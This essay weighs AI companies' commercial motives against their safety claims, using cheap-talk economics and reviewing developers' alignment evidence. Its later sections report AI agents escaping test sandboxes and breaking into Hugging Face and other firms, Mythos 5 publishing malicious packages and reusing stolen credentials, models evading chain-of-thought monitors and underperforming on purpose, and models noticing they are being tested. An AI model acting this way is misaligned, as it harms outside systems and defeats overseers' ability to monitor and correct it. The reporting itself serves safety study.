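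In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for pacing while Chinese open models were undercutting American ones. She also said that the companies had real safety concerns alongside their "commercial anxiety".

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, thinks many of the companies' beliefs about safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". He objects to letting the companies decide what counts as safe, not to regulation itself. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report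 serious incidents, and he also wants stronger competition rules.

The companies' best reply is that their proposals cover only frontier models and so leave small developers alone. This answers the worry about start-ups, but it is much less reassuring for developers whose open models reach the frontier, as Kimi K3 did. Those developers are the competitors the closed companies have most reason to fear.

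Loke's point about timing is suggestive, but the Hugging Face break-in and Kimi K3 both came in the summer of 2026, and either could have prompted the calls for pacing. An argument can also serve a company's interests and still be correct. Requiring clinical trials, for example, protects patients from dangerous medicines even though it also keeps small companies out of the market. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire who has no closed model to sell, told Tom's Hardware that the harm from open models stripped of their refusals outweighs the benefit to security researchers.

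### The case that light rules protect Meta and Nvidia

Meta and Nvidia have a commercial reason to play down the danger, just as Anthropic may have one to exaggerate it. Nvidia's incentive is the simplest, because pauses in training, limits on open weights and export controls would all reduce its sales. Huang has opposed or criticised all three. He publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting controls on chip sales to China, according to Big Technology. When he rallied other companies behind the July letter on open weights, he was also defending Nvidia's sales to customers who buy chips to run models themselves.

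Meta gained most from openness while it was behind. A company that lags the leaders and doesn't need to sell its models can cut into their profits by giving away a model nearly as good as theirs. The lack of common rules also suits Meta as it tries to overtake the leaders, because nobody can make it pause for evaluators or wait for a competitor.

People rarely call it regulatory capture when an industry weakens the rules that bind it, although the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has named this "corrosive capture". Von Thun's complaint includes this kind of capture. He argues that the Trump administration has let large technology companies turn economic power into political influence and cite national security in support of policies that may also serve their business. Companies on both sides of the risk dispute make this kind of national security argument whenever they invoke China.

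### Money in the 2026 midterms

American companies and their owners can fund super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs fought over AI before the midterms of 3 November 2026, mainly over whether national rules should replace state laws.

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light national AI rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and puts the Brockmans' combined gift at $25 million. The backers gave much more to politics as a whole. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026)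 reported $50 million from the Brockmans and $116 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, most of it for Republicans.

Public First supports stricter oversight and wants states to keep their powers. Anthropic announced a first gift of $20 million to the group in February 2026. By September the group's committee, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

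Meta set up its own committees. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed them with Leading the Future among the groups that people expected to buy favourable regulation, but expressed doubt that such spending swings many elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million that year to help state politicians friendly to the AI industry. State politics was a sensible target because states were passing AI laws while Congress was not.

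The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. A committee in Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million opposing him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. He lost the June primary by 39% to 35%. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees were so angry about the race.

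Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. Its win rate was higher largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may not help it much. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

The side that wants stricter rules therefore spent more, which shows that industry money doesn't all support one side. But opponents of stricter rules can achieve more with the same amount, because blocking a bill in Washington is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

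The donations match the donors' public positions, except in OpenAI's case. OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules in September, but its president had paid for a campaign against one of the country's best-known AI regulators. The two positions don't fully conflict, since a single light national law could satisfy both OpenAI and Leading the Future. Anthropic's donations don't prove that it is sincere, because the roughly $40 million it gave was only about 0.1% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year and would be a cheap investment if stricter rules held back its rivals.

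### What interest explains badly

Commercial interest explains the companies' positions best on the issue of open weights. Anthropic, which releases no open-weight models, has been the most worried about them, while Nvidia and Meta from 2023 to 2025 were the most enthusiastic. Commercial interest also helps explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Competitors were "blazing ahead" at the time, according to an executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

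OpenAI's position on open weights is more puzzling. It signed Huang's letter supporting them even though it mainly sells closed models and stands to lose customers to open ones. One explanation is that signing did it little harm and pleased Washington. Tom's Hardware also notes an Axios report from the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open models. OpenAI could want an American open ecosystem while trying to keep out its strongest Chinese competitors. That would suit its business, but it is more complicated than you would expect from a closed developer's interest alone.

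Meta's case fits less well. After turning to closed models in April 2026, it still signed the July letter, and Zuckerberg kept arguing that spreading capable AI widely makes people safer. If positions simply tracked products, Meta would have started calling open weights dangerous. It still releases some open models, and companies take time to change their arguments, but its message has at least lagged behind its interests.

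Delays seem to be the clearest exceptions to commercial self-interest, since all three companies have held back products that could have earned money. Amodei called Anthropic's delays "costly", according to Eadicicco, and the figures in the prospectus make that believable because the company relies so heavily on its newest models. But some of the caution also protects the business. Anthropic told investors that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, which protect its most valuable property as well as the public.

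Long-term interest could explain every delay, because an accident would bring lawsuits and new laws, but short-term interest could explain a hurried release just as easily. Since interest can explain either decision, it doesn't tell us which one a company will make. The claim that companies follow their commercial interests is useful only when it predicts something, such as that a company won't support a rule that costs it more than its rivals. Amodei's waiting period appears to contradict that prediction.

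### Beliefs that came before the business

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar businesses and much the same commercial reason to want strict rules, but only Anthropic asked for them when the White House sought public comments on its plan for AI in early 2025. This is the strongest evidence against a purely commercial explanation. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the 10,068 comments closely and used language models to sort the rest. They found that frontier developers and internet platforms tended to favour speed and light regulation, and that hardly any company argued for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws.

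One explanation is that people chose their employers based on what they already believed. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Anthropic's founders said they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. If so, their beliefs shaped the business, and they sell closed models partly because they were worried about open ones. Jan Leike also resigned from OpenAI over safety, in 2024, and joined Anthropic. Departures like his leave each company with staff who agree more closely with its leaders, even if nobody changes their mind about risk.

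This sorting explains sincere disagreement between companies, but it doesn't make any company's staff impartial. People who think nobody should build powerful AI don't usually work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff own shares in it. Some of them still say things that are unlikely to help sell shares. Weeks before the listing, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives.

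The companies' positions may also differ because they see different evidence. A developer whose models have broken into other people's systems, or have started to speed up its own research, has more reason for alarm than one whose models are further behind. This would explain why OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position after the Hugging Face break-in. It might also explain Alexandr Wang's warning, which came about a month after Meta released its first model to rival the leaders. But Zuckerberg had told the Financial Times only weeks earlier that normal guardrails would probably be enough, and he presumably had access to the same models and test results as Wang.

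## What can a listener learn from two biased experts who disagree?

An official who knows that both companies have something to gain can still learn from them. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser who has a stake in the decision, and when a second adviser with different interests helps. In their models, an expert is biased, even if sincere, when it wants the listener to act differently from how the listener would choose to act with the same knowledge. The size of the bias is the gap between the two preferred actions.

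### One expert whose claims nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel set out the basic model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert who knows a fact sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message costs nothing to send and the listener can't check it, so economists call it "cheap talk".

To apply a standard version of the model to the AI dispute, suppose the difficulty of alignment lies somewhere between 0 (trivial) and 1 (hopeless), with every value equally likely. An official wants rules whose strictness, on the same scale, matches the difficulty. A company knows the difficulty but wants rules 0.1 stricter than that. If the official took the company's figures at face value, a company that knew the difficulty was 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and the figures would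 soon mean nothing.

A vague message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only that the difficulty is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The official picks the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A company that knows the difficulty is 0.2 would like rules at 0.3. It tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65, which is much too strict.

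The same reasoning works for any bias *b*. Each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, so the company is most precise at the end of the scale that suits it least. The number of ranges, *N*, must satisfy 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the company's statements carry no information.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, honest communication between a biased expert and a rational listener always breaks into ranges like these. Under some further assumptions, it becomes more informative as their interests get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

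Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. An official who allows for his bias should probably interpret that as "high" and give little weight to the difference between 25% and 15%.

### Claims that someone can check

Companies also make claims that outsiders could check, such as the results of a safety test. Suppose each developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, which it can publish or withhold but cannot falsify. If the official assumes that any unpublished score is 0, every developer with a higher score will publish, even one with a 10, because publishing makes it look safer.

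Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between experts may be unnecessary. One interested party can be enough if the listener is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the party wants. Competition does not generally make up for a listener's naivety or lack of information, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to reveal any fact that another wants to hide. It can also do so if the listener is trying to serve the parties' own welfare. Otherwise, the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

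Most corporate statements fall between cheap talk and checkable fact, because a company can lie but may lose money by doing so. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), experts in this position exaggerate, and how much the listener learns depends on how much the experts lose by lying. Officials should therefore give more weight to statements that could lead to legal action against the company. Anthropic could lose far more money over a false statement in its prospectus than over a false prediction in a podcast.

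A company that expects people to doubt it also has reason to make its claims easier to check. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies an expert who gathers information in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport it. The listener is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the expert discovered. In a sense Escudé describes, the expert benefits when her claims become more verifiable. If Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings, it is therefore in their interest, as well as the public's, to give outside evaluators full access.

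Somebody also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be cheaper to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose a government wants evidence for tightening a rule and evidence for loosening it. Each search costs $1 million and succeeds 40% of the time. The government cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can only base pay on its final decision. It changes the rule if the searches find evidence for only one side and leaves it alone if they find evidence for both or neither.

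A neutral investigator who gets a bonus whenever the rule changes has little reason to do both searches, because a second discovery would cancel the first. Doing both raises the chance of a bonus only from 40% to 48%. The bonus would have to be $12.5 million to make the second search worthwhile, so the government would pay $6 million on average for $2 million of work. If the searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough. With two advocates, each has a 24% chance of winning, so a bonus of about $4.2 million covers the cost of one search, and the government pays $2 million on average for the same evidence.

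The model fits Meta and Anthropic fairly well because each gains if its side wins, even though the government doesn't pay them to argue. But it requires both sides to search for evidence. Zuckerberg has offered no technical case for his optimism, so the public argument for light rules may be weaker than the best available evidence would allow.

A company can also mislead through its choice of tests, without lying about the results. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is safe and will allow its release at 50% or more. A perfect test would lead to release 30% of the time. The developer instead designs a test that every safe model passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. The model now passes 60% of the time, and a pass raises the official's confidence to 50%, just enough for release. The developer has doubled its chance of release, even though the official knows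 how the test works.

A rival won't necessarily expose the weak test, because competition can increase or reduce the information that people get. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows this and identifies when competing companies always reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, whatever their interests. Roughly, each company must be able to add any evidence it likes to what the others provide. Rivals can do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can run, but not for a closed model still inside its developer's laboratory. Much of the dispute about loss of control is over closed models of this kind.

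Laboratory evidence suggests that competition helps, but less than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two competing senders together revealed more than a single sender, and the people receiving their messages earned more, but the senders still did not reveal everything.

### Two experts whose claims nobody can check

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a listener who consults two experts in turn and cannot check what either says. Both experts know the truth, and the listener knows how each is biased. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, because each can credibly concede points that go against their own bias. Even then, one round of advice never reveals the whole truth, though a longer debate with a chance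 for rebuttal can.

Which way a company leans depends on the question, however. Anthropic and Meta lean in opposite directions on how strict safety rules should be, so an official should hear both and let each reply to the other. Anthropic and OpenAI lean much the same way on that question, so OpenAI's agreement with Anthropic adds less than it seems to. In the model it would add nothing, but real companies run different tests, so one may know something the other doesn't.

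*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two experts can generally reveal everything they know when there are several issues, even if their interests conflict extremely with the listener's. Suppose one company wants stricter testing than the official would choose but has no stake in open weights, while another has a stake in open weights but none in testing. The official can ask each company about the issue where it has no stake and believe both answers. Even when both companies have a stake in both issues, each company usually wants what the official wants on some combination of the two.

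The two companies' biases have to point in different directions that are not exact opposites. A working-paper version of Battaglini's article gives a sufficient condition for simple preferences, which is that the experts' ideal outcomes are linearly independent. This means that neither company's ideal outcome is a multiple of the other's, including a negative multiple. If Meta wanted exactly the reverse of what Anthropic wanted on every issue, both would be neutral on the same combination of issues and partisan on everything else, which would leave the official with a single disputed issue. Two companies that disagree about everything are therefore less useful to the official than two that disagree about some things. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin pointed out in 2007 that when the issues are related, an honest answer about one also changes what the listener believes about the other, and an expert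 who expects this may not answer honestly.

### A worked example

The official in this example thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. One company gains from rules and the other loses. Each company either warns or reassures. The pro-rules company warns with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.7 if it is easy. The anti-rules company warns with probability 0.3 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. These figures are made up to represent two biased companies that both know something about how hard alignment is.

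For now, we assume that the statements are independent in the sense that, once we know whether alignment is hard, knowing what one company says doesn't help predict what the other will say. We can then multiply the probabilities of the individual statements to get the probability of hearing both. If the official starts from even odds, the new probability that alignment is hard is the probability of hearing both statements if it is hard, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of hearing them if it is easy.

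| What the official hears | Chance if alignment is hard | Chance if alignment is easy | Belief that alignment is hard | Possible beliefs without independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rules company warns, anti-rules company reassures | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 50% | 46% to 54% |
| Both warn | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 79% | 67% to 100% |
| Both reassure | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 21% | 0% to 33% |
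| Pro-rules company reassures, anti-rules company warns | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 50% | 0% to 100% |

In the most common outcome, which happens 63% of the time, each company says what suits it and the official learns nothing. The official's belief stays at exactly 50% only because the two companies' figures mirror each other, but other plausible figures would move it very little. For example, if the anti-rules company warned with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1 when alignment was easy, the official would end up at 49%.

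The companies' statements probably aren't independent, because both read the same research and react to the same events. Suppose that 20% of the time, some alarming incident makes both companies warn regardless of how hard alignment is, and that they otherwise behave as before. The chance that both warn becomes 0.416 if alignment is hard and 0.256 if it is easy, so warnings from both now raise the official's estimate that alignment is hard only to 62%. After the break-in at Hugging Face, several companies expressed alarm within weeks of each other, and an official should not have counted each company's alarm as a separate discovery.

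Dependence can also make agreement more convincing, as when the anti-rules company likes to contradict its rival but both warn anyway. The last column of the table covers every possible kind of dependence, as long as each company still warns as often as in the original example. The expected disagreement always leaves the official's probability between 46% and 54%, so this result hardly depends on independence. The effect of a double warning is much less certain, with a range of 67% to 100%.

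### Why a statement against interest counts for more

A statement against interest is a claim that works to the speaker's disadvantage, such as a warning from the anti-rules company in the example. Heard alone, that warning raises the official's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%, while a warning from the pro-rules company raises it only to 56%. The anti-rules company's warning counts for more, even though the company is no more honest or better informed than its rival, because it rarely warns when alignment is easy.

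The same holds for reassurance, which lowers the belief to 25% when it comes from the pro-rules company but only to 44% when it comes from the anti-rules company. An official should therefore pay special attention when Anthropic says a danger is smaller than people think, or when Meta says it is larger.

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) argues that a decision-maker can rationally prefer an adviser who shares their leaning, because that adviser's dissent is what might change their mind. Suppose an official favours light rules and will tighten them only if the chance that alignment is hard reaches 60%. A warning from the pro-rules company raises the official's estimate only to 56%, so it can never change the official's mind, but a warning from the anti-rules company can. An official who favours strict rules and would relax them only if the chance fell below 40% should listen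 to the pro-rules company instead.

How much an official can learn from such a statement depends on whether it really is against the speaker's interest. Alexandr Wang's November warning that humanity might lose control of AI seems to go against Meta's interest, since Meta opposes a joint slowdown. But it could also have helped Meta by suggesting that its own models were close to superintelligence, just as it was trying to show that it had caught up with its rivals. If this incentive made the anti-rules company warn with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1 when alignment was easy, its warning would raise the official's probability that alignment is hard only to 55%.

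Anthropic has competing interests as well. When Jan Leike wrote that alignment increasingly looked solvable, he weakened the case for the strict rules that might suit Anthropic. But he also strengthened the case for Anthropic's existence, and customers would rather buy from a company that thinks its product can be made safe. Anthropic's usual warnings about AI risk are therefore not enough reason to treat his optimism as a concession.

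A costly delay can also count as a statement against interest, but officials should be careful about what they infer from it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was stronger evidence about that model than about whether alignment is hard in general.

### How well the theorems fit the AI companies

Officials can check some of the companies' claims and not others. Test results and incidents can be checked, like the claims in Milgrom and Roberts's model, so an official should ask why a result is missing. When Meta released Muse Wonder before its full safety report, a sceptical official had reason to suspect that the report contained something awkward. That inference is weaker when a company may have an innocent reason for withholding a result, such as protecting trade secrets or needing more time to finish the tests. Claims about systems that don't exist yet, such as Amodei's warning that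 a swarm of agents could take over the internet or Zuckerberg's view that normal guardrails can be trusted, are cheap talk because nobody can currently check them.

The companies also share an interest in continuing to build powerful AI. They disagree about rules and speed, but a finding that nobody can build it safely would hurt all of them. Their biases point the same way on that question, so in Krishna and Morgan's model an official would gain nothing by consulting a second company. Suppose each company says "we can build this safely" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.7 if it is false. An official who starts out 50% confident that the claim is true and hears it from two companies would reach only 62%, even if their statements were independent. The disagreement between Meta and Anthropic doesn't protect officials from a mistake that suits both companies. To judge whether powerful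 AI can be built safely, officials need to hear from people who would lose nothing if it can't.

The companies may not know the answer either. Crawford and Sobel, Krishna and Morgan, and Battaglini all assume that the experts know the truth and that the only difficulty is getting them to reveal it. But Anthropic has said that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and even perfect honesty doesn't help much if the experts are guessing. If two companies report exactly what they believe, each has a 60% chance of being right, and both independently warn, the official's confidence in the warning reaches 69%. That is less than the 79% reached with two biased companies in the worked example. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model fits better because its experts start out knowing no more than the listener and choose which evidence to produce.

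An official may also misjudge how biased a company is. In the worked example, a warning from the pro-rules company makes the official 56% confident that alignment is hard. If the official thought instead that the company would warn with probability 0.9 when alignment is hard and only 0.1 when it is easy, the same warning would make them 90% confident. An official who thought the company was equally likely to be biased or impartial would be 69% confident. This gives a biased company a reason to sound impartial, for example by admitting minor faults. It also means two officials can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same warning because one trusts Anthropic more than the other does.

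*Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) examines two experts advising a listener who is uncertain about both the direction and the size of their biases. The listener can choose only from a limited set of policies, as real governments do. The experts can still reveal everything in some cases, depending on how the range of possible biases relates to the limits on policy. In those cases, an official doesn't need to know exactly how much Anthropic would gain from a testing law or how much Meta would lose, and a rough idea of which way each company leans can be enough. The model does assume that both companies know the truth.

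## Do the companies disagree about the technical evidence on alignment?

The companies disagree much less in their technical reports than in their speeches. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all report that their newest models behave better than earlier ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also report that checking whether a model's good behaviour is genuine is getting harder. All three had models break into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. They have not settled whether methods that mostly work on today's models will work on much more capable ones, and people inside each company also disagree about it.

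### Anthropic's rating of "low"

Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment in its models will cause catastrophic harm. It rated this risk "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, and "low" two months later for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic had already set the rating at "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the month before it released Opus 5.5, so the change doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Anthropic explained the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, saying that incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept the rating in Opus 5.5's *System Card* (2026). The change is a useful admission that Anthropic trusts its own knowledge less.

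The rating is a judgement, and the word "very" makes little difference to it. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. A month later the company discovered that Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site during a test.

In the August report, Anthropic backed the rating with eight claims. The most important are these:

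- Its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm without anyone noticing.
- The kinds of misbehaviour that it knows about would do little harm on average.
- Its models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed.
- A severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little harm on average.

If Anthropic is wrong and a model does have a hidden, pervasive misalignment, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its rating therefore depends heavily on that misalignment being absent, which is also the hardest thing to test. Anthropic says its argument is limited partly because a model's dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and because models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

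The argument became somewhat weaker in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted that the new model was better at acting covertly and that this weakened two of the claims about hidden misalignment. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" because it thought it had more than enough evidence for its conclusions. Thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating, but worried that judging each model by how little it differs from the last could keep an argument in use after the evidence for it has gone.

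Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, has also increased. To measure it, Anthropic has an investigator use interpretability tools to look inside the model during test conversations. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of conversations scoring at least 6 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

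Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changes behaviour. The results could look too good if a model behaves well because it knows it is being watched, or too bad if it does something destructive because it thinks nothing in a test is real. Outsiders can't correct the results without knowing which way they are skewed.

A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if it is more capable, because it can do more damage when it does misbehave. In April, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. Suppose an older model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time, an average of $1 per task. A newer model that misbehaves once in 4,000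 tasks but causes $10,000 of damage each time averages $2.50 per task.

### OpenAI's Astra behaves better but is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, described the model as a significant step forward in alignment over GPT-5.6 Sol and gave three main kinds of evidence.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also tested the models in realistic browsing and office settings, looking for problems such as unauthorised transactions, lost data and attempts to get round controls. The share of computer-use tests with misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%.

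The third test copied a feature of the Hugging Face break-in by giving the model a difficult or impossible task and checking whether it would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test already knowing which failure to look for. A score of zero also doesn't rule out failures, since a model that never fails in 100 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Later the same month, other internal tests led OpenAI to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

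OpenAI also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or behaviour, and it works only if the reasoning reveals them. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which limits how much complicated planning it could conceal.

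OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide. They show that Astra can evade monitoring, but provide little evidence about whether it would do so on its own. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra can solve, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Monitors can learn less from a model's written reasoning when it can work out more silently. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried by the trend". OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

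These admissions are strong evidence because they weaken the case for a product that OpenAI was releasing the same day. According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who helped produce them as the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and said that the AI companies were not being careful enough, which he blamed on their safety culture. His criticism is a reason to ask what OpenAI does with results like Astra's, though it does not make those results wrong.

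### Meta's reports on its Muse models

Meta makes similar claims with less detail. It called Muse Wonder, released in October, its most aligned model to date. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) describes the model card, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, Muse Wonder reaches the company's "high" threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower in all three areas.

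Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", while Meta rates each area as "moderate or lower" after safeguards, using the thresholds in its own framework. The two ratings are not comparable, so readers can't use them to tell which company has the safer model.

The safety section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) focuses on privacy, refusing harmful requests and cyber defence. These matter for an agent that reads people's messages and calendars, but they are not evidence of how a model would behave if it could escape supervision.

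Experience with Muse, the consumer agent, has been mixed. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a November Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, drew on more than two dozen internal posts about the agent's unwanted actions. One employee received bank balances that were not his. Muse reminded another to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

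Meta called these isolated incidents. It said that many of the alleged leaks between accounts were made-up content, and that people explicitly grant access to other apps. If that is right, the bank balances were a reliability problem. The Signal case is closer to alignment, because the agent used information that its user did not know it had. None of this was catastrophic, but it suggests that pre-release tests did not anticipate everything the agent would do, as also happened at Anthropic and OpenAI.

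### Break-ins during tests

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's review in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored. Small failure rates matter when developers run so many agents. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did.

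Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

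Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in another company's system and changed that company's internal environment. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the firm running the test. Irregular also ran the tests in Anthropic's incidents and a test in which OpenAI's Sol exploited a basic flaw in a live website. These cases should therefore count partly as one mistake that involved several companies' models.

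Google also had a test incident in 2026, so developers with opposed public messages had similar failures. Misconfigured tests contributed to several of the incidents but can't explain all of them. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for some of its cybersecurity tests. In 10 of the institute's 122 tests, agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet. Almost all of the 19 incidents involved Mythos 5, which created fake identities and tried to persuade real software maintainers to approve malicious code.

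In July Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying Claude had good reason to think everything it reached was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that account and said it had relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

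When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do it in the real world. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

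Meta gave much the same explanation for Muse Spark that Anthropic first gave for its Claude models and has since abandoned. Meta could still be right, because one of the Claude models did stop its attack once it identified its target as real. But Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to find out that its first account was wrong, so Meta's statement about a configuration error isn't enough to settle the question.

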